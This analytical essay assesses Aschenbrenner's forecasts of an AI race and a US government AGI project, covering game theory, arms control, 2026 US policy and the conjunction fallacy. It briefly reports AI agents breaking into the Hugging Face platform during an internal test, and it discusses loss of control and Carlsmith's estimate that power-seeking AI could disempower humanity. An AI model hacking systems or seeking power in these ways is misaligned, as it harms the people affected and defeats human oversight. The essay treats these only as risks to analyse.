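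Now suppose that any race, even by one country alone, ends in catastrophe with probability p, and that everyone then gets 0. Racing alone is worth 4(1 − p) on average, which equals the 3 from mutual restraint when p is 25%. Above 25%, a country that expects its rival to show restraint does better by restraining itself too. A country that expects its rival to race should still race, because 2(1 − p) is more than 1 − p. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, in which mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable and the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other.

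Let q be a country's trust in its rival, measured as the probability it assigns to the rival showing restraint. Restraint is then worth 3q + (1 − p)(1 − q) on average, and racing is worth (1 − p)(2 + 2q). Restraint is the better choice when q is greater than (1 − p)/(3p).

| Chance that a race ends in catastrophe | Confidence in the rival needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| 10% | No confidence is enough |
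| 25% | 100% |
| 30% | 78% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 75% | 11% |

The 25% threshold depends on the value of winning. If winning alone is worth W, the threshold is 1 − 3/W. If superintelligence could not overcome nuclear deterrence, so that winning was worth only 3.2, a chance of catastrophe of about 6% would be enough to turn the game into one of trust. If winning was worth 6, the threshold would be 50%. Someone who believes, as Aschenbrenner does, that the survival of freedom and democracy is at stake can rationally accept a much higher chance of catastrophe.

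He would also object that a lone leader faces less danger than two countries in a close race, because it can slow down and still stay ahead. If a comfortable lead reduced the chance of catastrophe to 10%, racing alone would be worth 3.6 and countries would again be tempted to break a treaty. Disagreement about the danger could have a similar effect. If Washington put the chance of catastrophe at 30% and Beijing put it at 10%, Beijing would race whatever it expected Washington to do.

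*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), written for RAND, finds a similar pattern in more elaborate games. In the single-round version, both countries sabotage each other. Competition gets worse when Root adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the option of a first strike. Cooperation could become possible once he includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse or AI systems with the wrong goals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

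### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions that motivate a race to superintelligence also imply that the race is dangerous. For the sake of argument, they accept that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first.

A rival in that position has good reason to attack before the leader finishes. The leader could avoid this if the rival had not noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no need to race. The leader could also try to hide the project, which would be very difficult at that scale. Or the rival might hold back because it thought it could win, but then the race would be close and the leader would not have the safety margin that Aschenbrenner wants. Better security would make it harder for the rival to keep pace by stealing the leader's work, but would also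 give it more reason to attack.

Loss of control would also be more likely and more harmful. A decisive advantage requires very fast progress, which leaves little time to develop methods of control. An AI system that could defeat every military would threaten the country that built it if its developers lost control of it. Even a controlled superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it the same advantage over their fellow citizens, so an American victory might not preserve American democracy.

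Katzke and Futerman illustrate the choice with their own payoffs. Each country gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0, which is the only reading of their table that fits their argument. A country should then choose restraint if it is more than 11% confident that its rival will. In the game above, the threshold is that low only when the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Their payoffs therefore describe an extremely dangerous race, but Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is.

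Katzke and Futerman concede that a smaller danger of losing control could favour racing. In one example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. A government that cared only about its own survival would go ahead. They answer that a treaty could reduce the second risk. They think even imperfect inspection could build enough trust, because a superintelligence project would need huge, visible data centres.

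Arms-control research gives reasons to doubt this. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are often identical and deeply integrated, so inspectors would need access to military and economic secrets. Katzke and Futerman accept this for AI in general but expect a superintelligence project to be separate from ordinary civilian work. That looks doubtful in 2026, when companies build their most advanced models for paying customers. Katzke and Futerman also acknowledge that control would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far less computing power.

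*The Manhattan Trap* is therefore more convincing as a case against racing than as evidence that a treaty would work. A critic could reject its conclusions by denying that superintelligence would be decisive, but that would also remove the main reason to race. A LawAI commentary similarly argues that the winner of the race will not rule the world if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, and that an AGI that undermines deterrence is a grave threat to international security whoever wins.

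### Whether a forecast can cause a race

In a trust dilemma, a country's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do, so a widely believed forecast of a race can help cause one. Some critics of the essays make this argument using securitisation theory, which studies how leaders justify measures that people would normally reject by presenting an issue as a threat to survival.

The critics rely on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied how great powers responded to dangers that threatened all of humanity. Cooperation tended to fail when governments treated a danger mainly as a matter of national survival, as they did with atomic energy in the 1940s. It was more successful on ozone depletion, which they came to see as a common threat. Aschenbrenner says his forecast of a government project is descriptive, but he also tells Americans that superintelligence is a matter of national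 security and that their country "must win" (p. 127). If officials in Washington and Beijing accept this, each side will trust the other's restraint less, which alone can be enough to make both race in the game above.

AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh titled his 2026 chapter on the rhetoric and reality of the AI race "The most dangerous fiction". Rendall and colleagues cite the chapter and write that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States, while China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

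It is hard to tell how much influence the essays have had. In November 2024, five months after they appeared, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, but the timing alone does not show a connection. Washington's limits on chip exports to China also predate the essays. The critics give a good reason to describe China's intentions carefully, but they do not show that the essays' forecast is wrong, since a self-fulfilling forecast comes true.

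### The US–China dialogue of 2026

In late September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" and planned the next exchange for no later than November. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would count or what information the two sides would share.

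Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason for a warning would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Both governments would first have to make their companies report such incidents and then agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

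By 11 November the two countries had launched the dialogue but were still setting up the channel, according to remarks by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Bessent also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology.

These arrangements show that two governments can compete over superintelligence and still agree to warn each other about accidents. They do not limit what either country may build, so they do not test Aschenbrenner's claim that a treaty would collapse through breakout. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and signed their first limits on strategic weapons nine years later. On Aschenbrenner's timetable, superintelligence would arrive well before a similar process could produce a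 treaty.

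## The government project and the nationalization of the labs

Aschenbrenner expects that no treaty will hold and that no private company will be able to handle superintelligence. His argument therefore ends with the US government taking charge through The Project. He predicts that "some form of government AGI project" will exist by 2027/28 (p. 141).

### What he predicts

In its chapter "The Project", *Situational Awareness* predicts that the leading labs will merge "voluntarily" (quotation marks in the original, p. 142). Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. A few hundred researchers, the core of the AGI effort, would move to a secure location while builders put up the trillion-dollar cluster at record speed (p. 146). The United States would also form a closer alliance with Britain, Japan, South Korea and other democracies, modeled on the Quebec Agreement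 of 1943, a secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on nuclear weapons.

Aschenbrenner expects the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026/27 (p. 144). He expects The Project to be under way "by late 26/27/28" (p. 146), which means by the end of 2028 at the latest.

Aschenbrenner is less definite about the form the Project would take. It need not be literal nationalization, meaning state ownership of the companies, "though it might!" (p. 145). He expects "a more suave orchestration" and offers two models. The labs could deal with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or they could set up a joint venture with the big cloud companies and the government.

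The defense-contractor and joint-venture models differ more than Aschenbrenner suggests. Boeing and Lockheed Martin are rival companies with private shareholders, and Boeing also sells planes to airlines. An AI industry organized this way would have several competing labs with military contracts, which would not be a big change from 2026. A joint venture would end the competition between the labs. A small precedent is United Launch Alliance, which Boeing and Lockheed Martin formed in 2006 to launch satellites for the government.

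### A scale of state control

State control of AI could take at least five forms, from the loosest to the tightest.

| Degree | What the state does | Who decides what to build |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Sets rules, tests models and may block a release | The companies |
| Contracts | Pays for particular systems and attaches conditions | Each company, with the state as a customer |
| Compulsory orders | Makes companies do, or stop doing, particular work | The companies, except where an order applies |
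| Joint venture | Directs and helps to fund one merged project | The state and the companies together |
| Ownership | Owns the labs | The state |

The phrase "some form of government AGI project" is so loose that almost any heavy federal involvement could seem to confirm it. A fair test therefore has to use the forecast's details. A joint venture or state ownership by the end of 2028 would confirm the forecast, provided the state was directing the work towards AGI. Regulation alone, however strict, would refute it. Aschenbrenner writes that proposals for licensing and safety standards seem to make "a category error" (p. 141).

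Contracts and compulsory orders are harder to judge. They would confirm the forecast if they let the government set the leading labs' research goals and made the labs pool their work. The forecast would be wrong if each lab kept choosing its own goals and only sold its models to the Pentagon.

A government can also own part of a company without controlling it. Holding a tenth of the shares with no vote would not let it direct the company, whereas being able to refuse a licence would give it great power even if it owned no shares. A purchase of shares would therefore not be enough to confirm the forecast.

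Aschenbrenner also writes that if a lab developed superintelligence tomorrow, the federal government would of course step in. This conditional claim is more plausible than the dated forecast but harder to test. If no lab is close to AGI in 2028, the date will have been wrong, but we still won't know whether the government would step in once a lab developed superintelligence.

### Reasons to act and reasons to expect action

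Aschenbrenner gives four reasons why he thinks the government must run the effort (pp. 146–153). One is security, which he describes here in more detail than before. The core researchers would face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave. They would work in a SCIF, a facility built for handling secret material, and the government would physically protect the data centres.

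Aschenbrenner also wants what he calls a sane chain of command. He thinks superintelligence will at first be the most powerful weapon in existence, and that a chief executive who controlled it might be able to overthrow the government. The executive would not need employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of them (p. 147). Aschenbrenner has little faith in the labs' special governance arrangements, which "collapsed the first time they were tested" (p. 148). He trusts the courts, the constitution and generals' readiness to refuse illegal orders, which have long restrained a heavily armed state.

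Aschenbrenner's safety argument is that at least some American labs would refuse to join a coordinated slowdown. He thinks regulation would be too slow for a year in which the situation changes every week. He imagines officials who see ambiguous warning signs in the next system and want to delay its training by three months, just as intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the current one.

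The last reason is the need to stabilize the world. The government would use superintelligence to protect infrastructure from hacking, guard against new biological weapons, and shut down rogue systems that other countries built carelessly. It would also enforce limits on who else could develop the technology.

Much of this could happen without a merger. Compulsory security standards, with help from the intelligence agencies, could protect model weights at several separate companies. Congress could pass a law on who may order a model's military use, and the Pentagon could buy cyber defences under contract. The best argument for a single project is the need for the labs to slow down together. A binding rule could also slow all the labs together if regulators could act quickly enough, which Aschenbrenner doubts.

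All four are reasons why the state should act, but Aschenbrenner presents his main claim as descriptive, so he must also assume that officials will see the same dangers and choose the same remedy. He says only that he is "sure" they will, once superintelligence is clearly a matter of national security (p. 148). But governments often fail to do what they have good reason to do. Officials who accepted his account of the dangers might also decide to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which would require a strong state but not a government AGI project.

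### Covid and the Manhattan Project

Aschenbrenner argues that officials will act. In his account, alarming events persuade most scientists and executives, officials come to agree with them, and the state then moves suddenly and on a huge scale. His two examples are the response to Covid in 2020 and the building of the atomic bomb.

Aschenbrenner draws the Covid example partly from his own experience. In late February 2020 he could see that infections were growing exponentially, but almost nobody took it seriously, and all he could do was "buy masks and short the market" (p. 143). Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP.

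The episode supports his view that Washington can spend trillions at short notice, but it gives much less support to the idea of a merger. Under Operation Warp Speed, the federal government paid several private drug companies to develop and manufacture vaccines, and the companies stayed independent and kept competing. Donald Trump also ordered General Motors to make ventilators. On the scale above, the government used contracts and a few compulsory orders.

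The Manhattan Project is closer to what Aschenbrenner has in mind, because the state owned the laboratories and factories even where private contractors ran them. The project started slowly. After Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, the government set up a committee, which took months to give the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000. A British report concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored it for months. The full effort began only in December 1941 (p. 145).

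No atomic bomb industry existed in 1939, however, so the Army could build one from nothing. A government that wanted to merge the AI labs in 2027 would have to persuade or compel their shareholders. It would also have less to offer them, because the largest technology companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI in 2026, whereas Fermi had needed public money even for basic research. If lenders and shareholders stopped funding the build-out, Washington might become the only source of money on that scale.

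The two examples also give very different delays. Congress acted on Covid within weeks, while 28 months passed between Einstein's letter and the full bomb effort. Counting 28 months from July 2026, when AI agents broke into the Hugging Face platform, gives November 2028, just inside Aschenbrenner's window. Counting from November 2024, when a congressional commission called for an AGI programme, gives March 2027. If the count began with an earlier warning, The Project would be expected to exist already.

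Aschenbrenner chose two cases in which the government acted, and others would also have supported his argument. The US government ran the railways from the end of 1917 until 1920, and during the financial crisis it took almost 80% of the insurer AIG and about 60% of General Motors. But these takeovers happened during a world war and a financial collapse. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the government tightened regulation but left nuclear plants with their owners. If this pattern holds, an AI system that got out of control would probably lead to regulation. A Chinese attack, or a crash that left the labs unable to pay for their data centres, would be more likely to lead to a takeover.

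Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

### Whether powerful technologies end up with the state

The economist Alex Tabarrok objects that electricity, computing and other technologies of great military value stayed in private hands. Judging by these examples, governments usually respond to a military breakthrough by giving companies large contracts rather than nationalizing them.

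American electricity is a more mixed case than this suggests. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, recalls that President Wilson began building a dam and factories at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, because the United States needed explosives during the First World War. Henry Ford offered to take them over in 1921, but Congress turned him down, and the site later became part of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. Public and private power have existed side by side ever since.

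One of Aschenbrenner's own examples supports Tabarrok. Aschenbrenner argues that private companies will eventually sell civilian superintelligence, and he cites Boeing, which made the B-29 bomber during the Second World War and later used its experience with military aircraft to build passenger jets (pp. 148–149). The B-29 cost more to develop than the atomic bomb, yet Boeing built it under contract, and the government did not have to merge the aircraft makers.

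Aschenbrenner could reply that superintelligence will be more like a nuclear weapon than a bomber aircraft. Private companies make parts for nuclear weapons, but the government doesn't let them keep a finished one. He notes that, by this standard, his version of The Project would be unusually private (p. 145). The comparison with nuclear weapons depends on his earlier claim that superintelligence gives a decisive advantage. Someone who expects nuclear deterrence to survive will find the bomber a better comparison and will expect the government to rely on contracts with the labs.

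*Should there be just one Western AGI project?*, from the think tank Forethought, argues that merging the labs would reduce racing among Western companies but could make China race harder. The effect on security is also unclear, because a single project would have fewer points of entry to guard but would attract more determined spies. Forethought leans against centralizing the work, mainly because it worries about concentrated power. Several labs can check one another and the government, while whoever controlled a single project would have no comparable rival in the West.

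In his argument about the chain of command, Aschenbrenner fears a chief executive with the power to stage a coup, but a president in charge of the only superintelligence project might have the same power. He trusts existing institutions to prevent that, though they developed when a coup needed the cooperation of thousands of soldiers and officials. His point that AI could replace a lab's employees applies equally to an army.

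All this gives companies, legislators and judges reasons to resist the merger, which makes his forecast less likely, though the merger could still happen.

A government willing to run the project might also be unable to. Aschenbrenner calls Washington "infamously dysfunctional" (p. 145) and says he is not confident that a government project would be competent. The record in 2026 supports his doubt. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, the administration settled on its June policy after several abrupt reversals. Four months later it still had not published its framework for frontier models, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered. Aschenbrenner can fairly answer that the bomb project began just as badly, but that project took more than two years to recover, and his window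 leaves about that long from the end of 2026.

### What the law allows

A president who wanted to start quickly would probably use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to accept orders for national defence and fill them before any others. The government could use it to give one cluster priority for chips, turbines and transformers. The act also allows the government to lend money to industry and to demand information. In October 2023, President Biden issued an order that used the power to demand information to make developers report very large training runs. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

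The act also gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they cooperate under a government-approved agreement. This may be the most useful part for Aschenbrenner's scenario, because rival labs that pooled their research could otherwise be sued for ending competition.

The act has limits that matter for the rest of the forecast. Its power over contracts excludes employment contracts, so the president could not use it to send researchers to a secure site. It also does not allow the president to take ownership of a company. The original act allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so.

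Full nationalization would therefore need a new law, and the Constitution would require the government to compensate the owners. Congress would also have to appropriate the trillions of dollars. So a president acting alone could issue compulsory orders and make a joint venture easier, but could not create The Project as Aschenbrenner describes it.

### The record up to December 2026

The table places the main federal actions and proposals since the essays appeared on the scale of state control.

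| Date | Action or proposal | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | A congressional commission calls for an AGI programme like the Manhattan Project | Contracts and compulsory orders (proposed) |
| November 2025 | Trump launches the Genesis Mission | Government research and contracts |
| Early 2026 | The Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk | A dispute over contracts |
| June 2026 | Trump asks developers for early access to their best models | Voluntary regulation |
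| June 2026 | Trump says the government may take stakes in AI companies | Part ownership (proposed) |
| July 2026 | The administration reportedly starts deciding who can use new models | Informal regulation |
| September 2026 | Six technology executives sign a White House accord | Voluntary regulation |
| October 2026 | The Super Intelligence Force starts work | Coordination and oversight |
| November and December 2026 | Members of Congress propose powers to block models | Regulation (proposed) |

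The oldest entry is the closest to Aschenbrenner's forecast. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, wanted it to fund a programme to reach AGI through multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The commission also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act. By December 2026, the main frontier AI bills in Congress were about restraining the companies' models.

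The Genesis Mission is the closest in rhetoric, since Trump's order compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. But its purpose is to speed up science by giving AI systems access to the Department of Energy's supercomputers and research data. Leading AI companies are partners and keep their own research programmes.

#### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic clashed rather than forming the smooth partnership that Aschenbrenner imagined. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that the Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to remove these limits. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued, and the case was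 still open in June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

The government's dispute with Anthropic supports Aschenbrenner's view that the military will not let a private company set the terms for a technology it considers vital. It also shows how far the two sides were from a "voluntary" merger. The government put pressure on Anthropic mainly by ceasing to buy from it, which pushed a leading lab away from the national security state. A president who later wanted all the labs in one project would have to reverse that policy or force Anthropic to join.

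#### Control over releases

The June order asks developers to give federal agencies access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before any wider release. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, and Tom's Hardware reports that another draft would have made the scheme compulsory. The final text rules out compulsory licensing. It also gives officials a role in choosing which outside organisations receive a model early, and Mondaq notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing them.

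In practice the government soon went further. Two people told CNBC in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Officials had also asked OpenAI to restrict its release of GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, but Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

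This is a striking amount of control for an administration that opposes regulation, but it applies when a company already has a finished model. Aschenbrenner writes that the government "will be at the helm" (p. 142), which would mean deciding what to train and where. The June order does not give officials that power.

#### After the shock

The agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July was close to one of the frightening demonstrations Aschenbrenner had predicted, the autonomous hacking of critical systems (p. 144), although an online AI platform is much less critical than a power grid. The first reaction in Congress came two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, when Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow down or shut down their systems.

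Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points to a gap in the bill, which might not have applied to the break-in that prompted it. The bill covers incidents outside structured testing and systems that companies offer to others, but the break-in began during an internal test of an unreleased model.

The White House accord of 29 September took the form that Aschenbrenner predicted, but the companies promised something different from what he expected. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia stood with the president and made a voluntary commitment, much as AI companies had done in 2023. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord relies largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety. Each company keeps its own models, staff and plans.

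Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days later and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Its task is to coordinate the government's work on AI and to produce a report within 120 days. Its name and the choice of leader sound like the start of The Project, but Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that it will not function as a research laboratory. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* adds that the administration does not present it as a conventional regulator.

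*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the force's first official meeting, on 15 October. The members adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers for a report on the risks, but did not discuss new laws or rules. One member, the defence official Emil Michael, was to build a system for labs to report breaches and other problems. The closest historical parallel may be the uranium committee of 1939, which also studied its subject before the government had decided to do much about it. Most such committees do not grow into a Manhattan Project, so the resemblance is weak evidence of what will happen next.

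The Justice Department also announced a task force in November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force coordinates prosecutions and lawsuits involving AI and guards against misuse by foreign states and criminals. Its job is law enforcement, on the assumption that private companies will continue to own the technology.

The US government has adopted Aschenbrenner's vocabulary faster than his beliefs. An order that Trump signed on 29 September tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows. The order applies the term to existing systems, whereas The Project depends on officials believing that something far more powerful is close. Officials had not reached a consensus on that by December. AP describes Trump as hostile to anything that could hinder the industry.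 Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that when Amodei proposed letting the government block training runs, the White House adviser David Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that help the biggest companies.

#### A spy scandal

Aschenbrenner thought that the discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs was fairly likely to help trigger The Project (p. 150). A related scandal broke in October 2026, though it involved a chipmaker rather than a lab. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts a New York Times report that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, was a Chinese intelligence asset. She had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who told Congress that he had not known she might be an asset.

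As Aschenbrenner predicted, members of both parties had strong opinions. They held hearings and pushed for tighter chip export limits, and the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist. Lau and colleagues describe no move to bring Nvidia or the labs under state direction. Proof that China had stolen a leading model might produce a stronger reaction, but this case shows that a spy scandal can lead to better enforcement of existing policy.

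#### Shares without a project

Support for public ownership has grown for reasons that have little to do with beating China. Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes one proposal, in which OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, while Anthropic did not take part. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on the same unusual agreement between the president and the left.

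Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues for full nationalization on the grounds that oligarchs should not control a weapon of mass destruction. This is very close to Aschenbrenner's case for a chain of command, although Ackerman also worries about jobs and freedom. On the other side, Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution produces calls for far-reaching political control. If he is right, such calls are weak evidence of what governments will do.

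A wealth fund would give the public a share of the profits, but it would not merge the labs, move their researchers or set their goals. The forecast could therefore still be wrong even if the government owned part of every leading lab in 2028.

#### What Congress may do next

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three bills that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any release of an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues see as formalizing the administration's existing practice.

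The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside the companies and let officials limit how fast a developer's models improve. In effect, officials could forbid fully automated AI research. Aschenbrenner expects the state to run such research as fast as it safely can, so the law would give Washington great power over the labs for nearly the opposite purpose.

The Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, which suggests the voluntary accord is becoming harder to ignore. The Force's report is due in mid-February 2027 if the 120 days run from its first meeting. A recommendation to pool the labs' computing power or research would be the first clear step towards The Project.

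New laws will take longer. The SAFE AI Act would allow emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately after it passed, but most of its other measures would start 18 months later. If Congress passed it in June 2027, those measures would take effect in December 2028, the last month of Aschenbrenner's window.

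## How likely the whole chain is

The last of the ten steps is a government project by the end of 2028, and the full story in the essays comes true only if every step does. Aschenbrenner calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" (p. 8) but doesn't estimate the probability of the whole story. Such an estimate could be too high because a well-told story seems more probable than it is, or too low because it multiplies a long list of cautious guesses.

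### Why detail makes a forecast less probable

Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. For example, the prediction that Washington will take over the AI companies after an intelligence explosion can't be more likely to come true than the prediction that Washington will take them over at all, which also covers takeovers after a war or a financial crash. Adding a cause, a date or a consequence to a forecast therefore lowers its probability or, at best, leaves it unchanged.

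People often judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, an error called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a fictional woman named Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. Most people in their experiments ranked "bank teller and active feminist" as more probable than "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Linda resembled their idea of a feminist, so the longer description seemed to fit her better.

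Professional forecasters made the same mistake about world events. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an online explanation of the result, points out that because each forecaster saw only one version, nobody could have taken the short version to mean a suspension without an invasion.

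A plausible causal link seems to account for much of this error. In another experiment, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question gave a different man's age instead, which could not explain the heart attack, only 29% made the error. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people consider how likely the effect is given the cause, and that this higher probability raises their estimate of both happening.

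The essays give such a cause at almost every step. Spending on chips leads to AGI, AGI to superintelligence, and superintelligence to a military advantage that governments cannot ignore. These links make the argument easy to follow and criticise. Tversky and Kahneman also accept that scenarios can show an outcome is feasible. But a reader who finds every link natural has judged only how likely each step is given the one before it.

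### Multiplying the steps

The chain rule turns those judgements into a probability for the whole. For three steps, it is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

A longer chain works the same way, with each new step judged as if all the earlier ones had happened. Ten steps at 90% each give 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Ten steps at 80% give 11%. For the whole chain to have an even chance, each of the ten steps would need a probability of about 93%.

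The rule is always correct, but it is easy to use the wrong numbers in it. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes a well-known case. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put the chance at 75%.

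Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. According to Arbital, people fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier stages had gone well. If Trump won four stages, he would be a much stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind in August. People also tend to give each stage a middling probability, so adding stages lowers the answer, and a sceptic can always add another. They may also treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it. Trump won enough delegates to avoid the convention fight that was supposed to be his sixth stage.

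Yudkowsky recommends never using the method, which goes too far because some outcomes do need many things to go right. One surprising election, picked out after the event, is also weak evidence that the method usually fails. A forum post, *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), makes the more testable claim that multiplying stages gives answers that are systematically too low.

### When steps stand or fall together

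An example with invented numbers shows how large the error can be. Suppose a forecast has five steps, and AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Each step has a 95% chance of happening if progress is fast and a 40% chance if it is slow. The average chance per step is 67.5%, and multiplying five of these gives 14%.

The correct method is to calculate the probability of the whole chain separately for each case, then average the results. The probability that all five steps happen is 0.95⁵, or 77%, if progress is fast, and 0.4⁵, or 1%, if it is slow. The average is 39%, almost three times the first answer.

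The chain rule gives the same 39% if the forecaster updates after each step, because every success makes fast progress more likely.

| Step | Average chance | Chance once the earlier steps have happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| 2 | 67.5% | 79% |
| 3 | 67.5% | 87% |
| 4 | 67.5% | 91% |
| 5 | 67.5% | 93% |
| All five | 14% | 39% |

The reasoning supports a figure of 93% for the last step, but the full forecast is still more likely to be wrong than right.

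The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that counting alternative routes can cause the opposite mistake. If five independent events could each lead to a government takeover and each had a 30% chance, the probability of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. A long enough list of routes can make almost anything look certain, especially if several are the same route under different names.

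### Two published estimates

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses the chain rule to estimate the chance that power-seeking AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Each premise has a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
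| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has lost power for good | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

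The product is about 5%. Carlsmith anticipated most of the criticism that Yudkowsky's argument implies. He warned that people struggle to imagine the earlier premises being true, that adding premises tends to lower the answer, and that a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false. He therefore treated 5% as a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that didn't require every premise.

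As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, since he already knew the first answer and admitted that he had grown used to thinking in six premises. Low estimates for the premises gave a result of about 1%, and high estimates gave about 40%. Raising each of the first five probabilities in the six-premise version by a tenth of its value would lift the result from 5% to 8%. By May 2022 his own estimate had risen above 10%.

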